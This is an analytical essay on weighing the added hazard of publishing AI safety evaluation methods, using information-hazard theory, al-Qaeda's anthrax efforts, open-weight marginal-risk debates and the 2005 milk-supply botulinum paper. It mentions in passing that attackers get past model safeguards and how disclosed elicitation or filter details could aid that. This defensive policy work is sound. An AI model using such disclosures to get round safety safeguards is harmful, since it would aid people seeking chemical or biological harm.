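# Judging the marginal hazard of disclosing a safety evaluation's methods

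## What a safety evaluation reveals when its methods are published

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, or whether a safeguard against such harm works. The harms include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests on new models. Developers usually publish the results in a model report or system card, and cite them when arguing that a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders need to know how the test worked to check that argument. But a full account of a test for bioweapons knowledge will contain some of that knowledge, or at least point towards it, and anyone can read a public document.

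### Three kinds of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorted biological evaluations by method in a December 2024 brief. The categories apply well enough to other harms.

In a benchmark, evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the answers, usually by machine. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons between models. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and adapt as they go, looking for dangerous abilities and gaps in the safeguards. In a controlled trial, evaluators give one group of people an AI system and another group only existing tools, such as internet search, then compare how well each group does a task at a computer or in a laboratory. The difference is the uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing the task.

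The three methods produce different things to publish. A benchmark produces a reusable list of questions with correct answers. Expert probing produces a record of anything that got past the safeguards. A trial produces tasks that real people attempted, along with notes on where they got stuck. Those notes would interest both a biosecurity official and a would-be poisoner because they show which steps are difficult.

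### What a full method description contains

A method description is the published account of how an evaluation was done. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a checklist for describing chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 items in six groups, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Descriptions of trials need more detail, such as what the comparison group could use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) covers similar parts of a method description and lists a possible hazard for many of them. The table lists the uses and risks of each part.

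| Part of the description | What an honest reader does with it | What a misuser might take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: the imagined attacker, their skills and resources, the harm they intend | Checks that the test fits the danger | A shortlist of the routes that specialists fear most |
| Tasks, with sample questions and answers | Judges difficulty and relevance; reruns the test | Correct answers to hard technical questions |
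| Scoring: answer keys, graders, how far graders agreed | Decides how far to trust the score | An expert's list of what a workable answer must contain |
| Model version and active safeguards | Learns whether the tested model matches the released one | The name of a capable model with weak protection |
| Elicitation: the prompts, tools and further training used to bring out a model's full ability | Sees whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test | Ways to get more out of the same model |
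| Results, error margins and human scores | Compares models with each other and with people | Confirmation that a model helps, and with what |
| Limitations | Avoids reading too much into the score | Usually little |

Evaluators can publish some parts of an evaluation, such as sample questions, in a form that helps honest readers but gives misusers almost nothing. McCaslin and colleagues print an example entry in which black bars cover the pathogen, the genetic target and the steps of the procedure. Readers can still see what kind of task it was, roughly how long the answer was, and that the question was at the 54th percentile for difficulty, which is most of what they need to judge whether the test was serious.

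Elicitation methods are harder to judge. The same model can score very differently depending on how testers prompt it and what tools they supply, and McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which single techniques raised scores enough to rival much larger models. A low score therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried, but the details needed to judge that would also show others how to draw more out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts wanted these details public but that there was no consensus. It mentions a possible compromise in which testers publish a measure of their effort, such as the number of hours spent, and withhold the technique.

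### Ideas, details and attention

The general term for the risk people worry about here is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He listed six ways information travels, each with its own hazard, and three of them matter a good deal for evaluation methods.

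A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard needs no specifics. Bostrom's example is the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires. Simply showing that something can be done may be enough to set others trying. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a long search for the good ones, and anyone who marks out a few of them shortens it. (The remaining three concern examples that people copy, what a message reveals about its sender, and the effect of vivid presentation.)

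Redacting a sample question addresses the data hazard. It does much less about the idea hazard and nothing about the attention hazard, because readers still learn that a company thought this kind of task worth testing. The threat model is mostly an attention hazard. A headline finding that a model can now do something dangerous is closer to an idea hazard, because people learn from it that an attempt may succeed.

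People disagree about how seriously to take attention hazards. A digest of writing on the subject, compiled by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, includes one author's view that discussing something already public creates no hazard. It also includes a reply, which seems stronger, that very few people may actually know information that anyone could technically look up, and that the typical criminal is no mastermind. The digest gives the example of the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had been feasible for years and then happened in a cluster once it was publicized.

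None of this justifies secrecy in general, and Bostrom did not argue that it does. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warned that clumsy attempts to hide an idea backfire, because an adversary who notices them will conclude that the idea is valuable.

### Al-Qaeda and the journals

Writers on biosecurity and publication often cite al-Qaeda's attempt to make an anthrax weapon, but they have drawn conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

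In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna (2009) describe the programme using captured documents and interviews with intelligence officers. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, and its military chief, Muhammad Atif, started it in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. A month earlier, Zawahiri had written to Atif about a book he was reading on such weapons. It had led him to further references, including articles in *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and he hoped Atif could find someone to obtain them.

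Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) give a much more alarming version in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND. They write that Zawahiri replicated methods from those journals, and that al-Qaeda, guided entirely by the open literature, built a high-containment laboratory and began to culture the bacterium. They cite Pita and Gunaratna, whose article does not support this. It records a request for some articles, and it mentions a high-containment laboratory only as a place that one of al-Qaeda's recruits apparently visited in Europe. The reading list was also outdated. The History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* reproduces a passage in which the journalist Alan Cullison, who bought the computers holding the messages, described the articles as mid-twentieth-century. The three books on the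 list dated from 1921, 1949 and 1964.

Zawahiri did not expect to get far by reading. In the same message he called finding a specialist the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way". He recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a disease-causing strain and complained about money, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree, continued the work in Kandahar until the US-led invasion in October 2001. Accounts differ on how close the programme came to succeeding. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that the two men did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. If Harmouch is right, the programme was more dangerous than Pita and Gunaratna suggest, but the danger still came from recruited scientists and a safe place to work. The programme did not fail for lack of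 a journal article in either account.

The messages are much better evidence of an attention hazard. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how simple they were to make. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the nerve gas attack that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But Zawahiri's account should count for a lot, because he was describing his own group's motives in a private message.

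*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares the al-Qaeda case with an earlier one, Japan's biological weapons programme of the Second World War. Western governments had publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva protocols, and Japan took the renunciation as a sign that the weapons were useful.

The anthrax case is weak evidence about the effects of publishing detailed methods. We can't know what would have happened in 1999 without the journals, but it is hard to see what would have changed. The case is stronger evidence about the effects of public warnings, and a safety evaluation with a worrying result is a kind of public warning. Two differences weaken the comparison. A cabinet member with a bag of sugar on national television reaches far more people than a table in a system card. Also, a warning can draw a group's attention to biological weapons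 only once. Groups that already want these weapons learn nothing from hearing that experts fear them, though they might learn something from hearing which AI model helps.

### What does publication add?

Reviewers often begin by asking whether someone could misuse a piece of information. In biology the answer is nearly always yes, so a reviewer who withheld everything that could be misused would have to withhold most of the life sciences. Lewis and colleagues point out that even the mechanism by which a common drug works might help someone engineer a pathogen to resist it, and they find no clear line between dangerous knowledge and the rest. Atanda and colleagues also accept that most information could conceivably be used for harm, so they limit their concern to a narrower class.

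A better question is what publication adds. The answer is the marginal hazard:

marginal hazard = expected harm if published − expected harm if withheld

The second term, the harm expected if the methods are withheld, is easy to forget but never zero. Part of it is harm that would happen anyway, because a misuser could find the same information in a textbook or ask a chatbot. The rest is harm that withholding itself causes. If nobody outside the company can examine a test, its mistakes go uncorrected, and a government may relax about a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy weakens those who would have to respond to an attack. When withholding causes more harm than publishing would add, the marginal hazard is negative, and publishing is the safer choice even for someone who cares only about preventing harm.

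Evaluators already reason this way about AI models. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The marginal hazard makes the same comparison for the document that describes the test, and the two quantities can differ. A model might help novices a great deal while the paper reporting it, which names no pathogen and prints no procedure, gives them almost no help. Or a model might fail a test badly, and the reassured evaluators might publish an answer key that is more useful than anything the model produced.

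The hazard of disclosure therefore needs to be judged separately for each part of an evaluation. Publishing a benchmark's answers might add to someone's ability to do harm, while publishing the number of questions does not. How much a disclosure adds depends on whether the information is already available, how specific and usable it is, who could use it, and how quickly it becomes outdated.

### Who decides

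Evaluators are the first to decide what to publish, usually alone, and they know the test best. One project described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and the release of its data, software and even accompanying papers was to wait for an information hazard review. But evaluators' own interests can affect their decisions. Scientists win jobs and grants by publishing, while a company under commercial pressure may prefer that nobody look closely at a hurried test. It can conveniently say the details are too dangerous to share, which outsiders cannot easily check. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*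 (2025), which compares three developers' reports with the STREAM checklist, notes that several companies already share many such details with outside organisations.

Journals and conferences get involved later, when the work is finished and the authors want credit for it. Their involvement is not new. Petro's *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community* describes how the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001 revived an old argument over whether open research helps bioterrorists. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), whose signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *PNAS*, asked journals to encourage forms of communication that "maximize public benefits and minimize risks of misuse". The editors also acknowledged that scientists share results through seminars, meetings and electronic posting.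 AI evaluations are normally shared this way, and many appear as system cards or blog posts on a developer's own website without any editor seeing them first. Lewis and colleagues stress another drawback of intervening late, which is that a public row over whether to print a paper draws attention to it and lets bad actors learn which approach the experts find most frightening.

Biosecurity reviewers, the experts and boards who judge whether someone could misuse biological research, know more than most AI developers about what an attacker would find difficult. Estimating a marginal hazard requires that knowledge. However, governments designed their review procedures for laboratories, and in particular for dual-use research of concern, which is life-science work that someone could turn to serious harm with little or no modification. In the United States, as Atanda and colleagues observe, the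 federal review process covers only research with federal funding. An AI company that funds its own benchmark can therefore publish or withhold it without review by any such board.

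## Four criteria for estimating the added hazard

Reviewers can't observe a marginal hazard directly, because evaluators either publish or don't, and only one of those outcomes can be seen. They have to estimate it from the text and from what is known about its potential readers. Four criteria matter most: counterfactual availability (how easily and how soon someone could get the same information elsewhere), actionability (how far a reader could act on the text as it stands), who could use the information, and how quickly the hazard fades. Much of the reasoning comes from biosecurity, and much of the rest comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which discusses AI research in general and followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its GPT-2 language model.

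### Is it available anyway?

The information in a paper is often already on the internet, but publishing it can still add hazard because public information can take weeks to find. Someone who already knows the answer will underestimate that time because they know which words to search for. A fairer test is to give the question to a competent person who hasn't read the paper, along with a search engine, an AI model and a day or two. If they find the same information in an afternoon, publication adds little hazard. If they find forty candidate answers and have no way to choose between them, the paper would add hazard by showing which one to choose.

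Attackers might discover the information themselves instead of finding it through search. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that one capable discoverer can then pass it to many others.

Availability also has to be judged for combinations of findings. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are still unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because it saves an attacker the most work. That piece may be a widely useful technique or laboratory know-how rather than an experimental result. For example, in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) accept discussion of the fact that some companies sell synthetic DNA without adequate screening, but they would treat a list of those companies as hazardous because it would save an attacker the work of checking companies individually.

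Safety evaluations can combine in the same way. A benchmark paper shows which tasks experts consider critical, a trial report shows where novices got stuck, and a system card shows which model did best. A reviewer who reads each document alone may pass all three, so reviewers need to read a new document alongside what is already public, including the evaluators' own earlier papers.

Some parts of a paper may already be public when others are not. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which studies how instructions affect attempts to break AI models, argues that its attack method and instruction templates were already public, so any added help to attackers came from its overall finding about how to write instructions. That seems reasonable, but one of the models' answers contained usable technical detail about a poison, and the paper reproduces only enough of that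 answer to show that the detail was there.

### From a concept to a protocol

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in the essay *Bioinfohazards*, separate ideas from implementation details, since an attacker may lack either one. Shevlane and Dafoe divide the outputs of AI research more finely, into basic results, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has a similar scale for what companies might tell outside evaluators about their safeguards. It runs from a general list of the safeguards in place to the exact thresholds at which a filter acts and the filter's trained weights, which would help an attacker design a way past it.

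To judge how actionable a paper is, a reviewer can list everything a reader would still need after finishing it: missing steps, materials, equipment, skill and money. The reviewer can then ask whether the paper has removed the hardest obstacle. This is a better test than length or technical detail, because a long laboratory procedure may be useless to anyone without years of practice, and a one-line prompt that defeats a safeguard works for anyone who can paste it. Lewis and colleagues note that information can also stand in for other resources. For example, reporting that a certain approach always fails could save a poorly funded group months of work, even though the report contains no instructions.

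MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, published its method but withheld its tools in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. It published the stages of its scoring process, the rubric and the error rates. It withheld the altered prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, so readers can't rerun them.

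Numbers can be more sensitive to disclose than structure. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its raw numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

### The people in the middle

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". It might include a trained scientist acting alone, or a group with money and one or two specialists, like the one al-Qaeda tried to put together in 1999. Their view is a more careful version of the argument, made by some people, that details hardly matter because novices can't use them and states don't need them.

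The claim about states is too broad. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publication helps even capable governments. States also differ a lot in capability. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against dismissing a risk by considering only the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power.

The claim about novices fails when the publication includes ready-to-run code, because some software attacks take almost no skill once the code is written. The middle group is therefore larger for some parts of an evaluation than for others. A threat model might help a capable group that is short of ideas, a worked answer might help someone who has already solved part of the problem, and an attack script might help nearly anyone.

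The added hazard depends on how many attackers there are as well as how skilled they are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can widely share information that is easy to discover, because the attackers probably already have it. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy insight can be risky, because many of them would never have reached it on their own.

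Not everyone who misuses information is hostile. Crawford and colleagues describe the spread of a rabbit disease through New Zealand in 1997, after the government had refused to approve the virus for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled the virus in and released it. A reviewer who considers only terrorists would overlook people like these farmers.

For each plausible group, a reviewer can ask whether its members could use the text and whether they would need it. The groups to worry about are those for which both answers are yes. MLCommons also considered whether a lack of information was what held attackers back. A better description of the method won't much help attackers who can't get the materials.

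### How a hazard ages

Fixes end some hazards quickly. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks take longer to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe recall a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy he saw was to replace the whole master-key system. Some biological weaknesses have no fix. For example, there is still no vaccine against HIV.

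Disclosure also stops adding hazard once others rediscover the information, though the danger itself remains. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that will become widely known in ten years if nobody reveals it now. Publishing today extends the period of exposure from 20 years to 30, an increase of half. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the 30-year risk, which looks like a mistake. Half of 5% is 2.5% of the existing risk, so a total risk of 10% would become 10.25%, not 12.5%. They are still right that revealing a secret a few years early can matter even if it would have come out anyway.

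Better tools, by contrast, can make old information more dangerous. Crawford and colleagues give the smallpox genome as an example. It posed little danger when it first went online, because nobody could build a virus from a sequence, but it became more dangerous as DNA synthesis got cheaper and better. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting the future hazard as well as judging the current one.

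A reviewer can test this by naming the event that would end the hazard, who has to bring it about, and when. If nobody can name such an event, it is safer to treat the hazard as permanent. The reviewer should also name a development that would make the hazard worse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a signed form for every decision to restrict material, which would record who could misuse the material and a date or condition for reviewing the decision.

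Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023) that a laboratory can publish later what it withholds today, but can't take back what it has published. This favours waiting and reassessing when the uncertainty is very large, though defenders go without the information in the meantime.

### A formula made mostly of guesses

A rough formula brings the criteria together:

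extra harm = (attempts per year × rise in success probability × harm per success × years until the information is public anyway) − harm prevented by defenders who read it

Suppose attackers make one serious attempt a year, with a 2% chance of success. A paper would raise that chance to 3%, and the same information would come out in two years without it. Leaving defenders aside, publication causes 1 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 extra successful attacks, or a one-in-fifty chance of an additional successful attack. If the information would have come out in two months anyway, the figure is 1 × 0.01 × 2/12, or about 0.0017, which is one chance in six hundred. If a successful attack would kill a thousand people, the expected number of extra deaths is 20 in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

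The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | What a reviewer can go on | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Past incidents and intelligence | Poor for biological attacks, which are rare and may stay secret |
| Rise in success probability | Trials of AI models, expert opinion, comparison with similar texts | A guess, since a trial of a model doesn't measure the effect of a paper |
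| Harm per success | Past attacks and modelling | Very uncertain for anything contagious |
| Years until public | Rival projects, recent papers, the pace of AI models | Fair if a rival paper is on its way, otherwise a guess |
| Harm prevented by defenders | Whether a fix exists and who would apply it | Fair for some software, a guess for most biology |

Modest changes to the inputs can change the estimate greatly. If attackers make one attempt a decade, the rise is a tenth of a percentage point and the lead is two months, publication causes about 0.000017 extra successes. The estimate of 0.02 is 1,200 times larger, and a sensible person could defend either figure.

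Specialists also have trouble estimating added hazard. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that starts with the risk in a world without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then estimates what the models add. The method still relies heavily on expert feedback. Casagrande's *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016), a summary for the US government's biosecurity advisers, describes a study of how risk changes when laboratories work on modified viruses instead of natural ones. The study team assessed accidents quantitatively but deliberate misuse only "semi-quantitatively". At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said that reviewers can't check many such fears against reality,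 and that their opinions vary widely. Scoring likelihood and severity on a grid would avoid the arithmetic but still require the same guesses.

The formula is most useful for comparing two versions of one paper. The number of attempts and the harm per success are roughly the same whether or not the paper includes the answer key, so a reviewer can often consider only how much the answer key would raise the chance of success.

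That shortcut fails for attention hazards, because a striking paper might lead more people to try. Suppose publication also raises the number of attempts from 1 a year to 1.5. The expected number of successes then rises from 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year to 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.045. Over two years that is 0.05 extra successes, two and a half times the original estimate.

A disclosure can also do little harm on average but carry a small chance of something terrible. MLCommons couldn't recall its results once they were out, so it judged each disclosure by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. That seems right for a contagious disease, but it would make much less difference for a test of whether a chatbot will write a phishing email.

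The two-month figure can understate the hazard when several groups publish in turn. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the prospect that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose twelve groups in turn each bring the information forward by two months. Each adds only 0.0017 extra successes, but together they bring it forward by two years and add 0.02. A journal or conference that sets rules for many papers should use the larger number. But if an evaluator can't stop a rival's paper from appearing in two months, ignoring that paper would give a false estimate of the effect of the evaluator's own decision.

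### When defenders gain more than attackers

The last term of the formula can outweigh the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this is more likely when defenders would not have learned about the problem otherwise, when many people will work on it, when an effective solution exists, and when the solution can spread easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, but research on nuclear weapons does not, since knowing how to design a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

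Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to fall somewhere between, because AI often exploits social habits that a software update cannot fix. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion was not a general case for secrecy.

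Only some of the problems that safety evaluations reveal can be fixed. If a test shows that a safeguard on a hosted model fails, the company can change the safeguard for every user at once. If users have downloaded the model, nobody can recall the copies. When a test shows that a model gives good advice about a pathogen, the company may be able to block the advice, but it can't change the underlying biology.

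The benefit of publication also depends on which defenders learn something new. A developer that ran its own test already has the results, so publication doesn't help it fix its model. The benefit goes to other developers, governments, DNA suppliers and researchers who might find a mistake. If only one company can make the fix, an outside evaluator can get most of the benefit by telling that company privately.

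The benefit to defenders also depends on timing. Suppose defenders who read the paper could lower the chance of a successful attack by 0.2 percentage points, and would otherwise have learned the same thing two years later. Early publication then prevents 1 × 0.002 × 2 = 0.004 successful attacks, which leaves a net increase of 0.016 in the two-year example. A shorter lead reduces both the harm and the benefit, so if the information will be out soon anyway, the case for publishing is weaker as well as the case against.

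*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, contains an unusually explicit judgement of this kind. The researchers published their measurements because companies already sell such manipulation, while defenders lack the figures they need to set priorities. They withheld the templates for generating the content. They were judging their own paper, but the division makes sense because a defender can use the measurements without the templates.

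### Marginal risk and its critics

The same comparison is central to the argument over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older technology already allow. An analyst using their framework works through six steps:

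1. Identify the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they did not say the studies were wrong. They then applied the framework to two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models made the images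 easy for non-experts to produce and good defences looked hard to find.

The judgement about software dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Applying it to today's models requires checking that assumption again.

The framework works for a method description if "this document" replaces "open models". Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Evaluators also haven't applied the idea very widely. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

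Most critics worry about the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) warns that if developers compare each new model with the most dangerous one already available, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) concedes that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", but says a fixed one could hold back careful developers while others carry on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, which makes a rise in total risk harder to notice.

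Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to this comparison in their safety policies. The comparison is difficult because a company can rarely tell how capable a rival's model is or how good its safeguards are. They also doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

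The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues against the whole idea of marginal risk. It imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether the existence of an equally careless laboratory would make this acceptable. It obviously wouldn't, but the comparison doesn't quite fit publication. A second careless laboratory can cause a separate accident, whereas a second copy of the same recipe adds little hazard if the first is easy to find.

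The author also complains that developers can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies that each add a little will together add a lot. This complaint applies more directly to papers, since evaluators can make the added risk look small by releasing a method in instalments. Nobody can withdraw a published paper or an open-weight model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before.

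Using two baselines works best. Comparing a paper with everything available today shows how much hazard its disclosure would add. Comparing it with what was available on a fixed earlier date, such as the start of the research programme, shows how much hazard a series of disclosures has added. If the first comparison keeps showing almost no increase while the second shows a large one, small increases are accumulating.

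### How AI models move the baseline

The finding that language models give no significant advantage over the internet to people looking for information about biological attacks is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies with that result in early 2024. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute also found non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

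A model can search a scattered literature, explain it and put the pieces together in minutes. This makes some publications less hazardous, because publishing a paper adds little hazard if a model would already give an attacker its contents.

But the same abilities can make other publications more hazardous. A model can explain a technical paper to a novice, suggest missing steps and help when an experiment goes wrong. Lewis and colleagues suggested that technical jargon and unwritten know-how offer some protection, but warned that it might not last. Crawford and colleagues thought publishing in an obscure specialist journal could avoid much of the risk. Both protections are weaker when a model can find the paper and explain it. The middle group grows to include people who would once have been novices, and a text that would have given them only a concept may now be enough for them to start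 work.

Which effect is larger depends on whether the paper contains something the models lack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper would once have raised a novice's chance of success from 2% to 3%, and that AI help alone now raises it to 5%. If the paper only repeats textbook knowledge, publishing it leaves the chance at 5%. If it contains an unpublished experimental result that the model can help the reader apply, the chance might rise to 8%, so the paper would add three percentage points instead of one. In a safety evaluation, textbook answers in a benchmark may therefore become less sensitive, while new laboratory results and notes on why people failed may become more sensitive.

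Evaluators can test part of what a paper adds by asking a model, in a secure setting, to produce the sensitive passage from public sources, then giving it the draft and checking whether its advice improves. They should test a model without safeguards as well as a public one, because a refusal doesn't show that the information is out of reach. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, and that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A detail that only a closed model can supply today may therefore be available from an open-weight model within a year, so estimates of availability should be dated.

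## Three biology papers on the milk supply, bird flu and botulinum toxin

Biology journals had to decide what to publish about dangerous subjects long before AI developers did. Three of their decisions are unusually well documented, and each depended on a different criterion. All three followed a statement that journal editors issued in 2003.

### What the editors agreed in 2003

On 9 January 2003, the US National Academy of Sciences held an open workshop in Washington on whether research papers might help terrorists. The American Society for Microbiology had pushed for the meeting because journals that covered infectious agents had faced the problem earlier than most. A smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met the next day, and their discussion led to the statement of the Journal Editors and Authors Group. Some of the signatories had faced the problem themselves. Ariella Rosengard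 had published a paper in 2002 on how the smallpox virus evades the immune system, and some critics saw the paper as a guide for terrorists. Nicholas Cozzarelli edited *PNAS*, which published it.

Under the statement, journals must publish enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, because neither medicine nor biodefence can advance without independent checks. But an editor who concludes that a paper would do more harm than good should have it modified or refuse it. These two commitments are hard to keep together. Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too dangerous to print, but admitted they could not "capture it with lists or definitions".

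The editors had settled who would decide and what they could do, but a comment in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* (2003) said the policy was "work in progress" and still had to define what a dangerous "cookbook" for terrorists would look like. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that there were still no agreed guidelines on when to modify or refuse a paper.

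### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his graduate student Yifan Liu built a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin, a potent nerve poison. Their paper, *Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply* (2005), was a vulnerability assessment, much like an AI safety evaluation, in which they imagined an attacker, estimated the damage and looked for defences. They could not work out how much toxin an attacker would need, because the effects of different doses on people are too uncertain, but they estimated that a large enough release could poison several hundred thousand people.

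They wanted the government to act on this. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, their main recommendations were better pasteurization, a botulinum test for all milk before delivery, and mandatory compliance with federal security guidelines that were then voluntary.

The government objected late. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein had discussed the paper in autumn 2004 with the dairy industry and with officials from the White House and two departments, including Health and Human Services (HHS). He then sent a copy to an HHS official who had asked for it, heard nothing, and assumed there was no problem. After *PNAS* had accepted the paper and given reporters an advance copy, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at HHS, asked the academy, which publishes *PNAS*, to hold the paper back. He called it a "road map for terrorists" and said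 it gave too much detail about weak points in the supply chain. The journal postponed publication, planned for late May 2005, and the academy met officials to discuss their concerns.

The idea reached the news despite the delay. Wein described the attack in a *New York Times* opinion piece on 30 May, and a dairy industry representative said the story eventually ran in more than 500 newspapers. Withholding the paper could no longer prevent much of the attention hazard, and the dispute with the government had, if anything, made the story bigger.

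The academy's council decided to publish the paper as originally accepted, and it went online on 28 June. HHS still disagreed, and a spokesman said that his department, not the academy, would have to deal with the consequences. But HHS could only advise against publication. As Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, explained that October in an editorial about a different paper, officials can ask a journal not to print something, but they can't forbid it unless they classify the research.

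### Was the information already public?

Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial. His main argument was that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about the minimum amount of toxin, and that anything else in it that mattered to a terrorist was "already immediately available" to anyone with access to the web. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that Wein and Liu made a similar argument.

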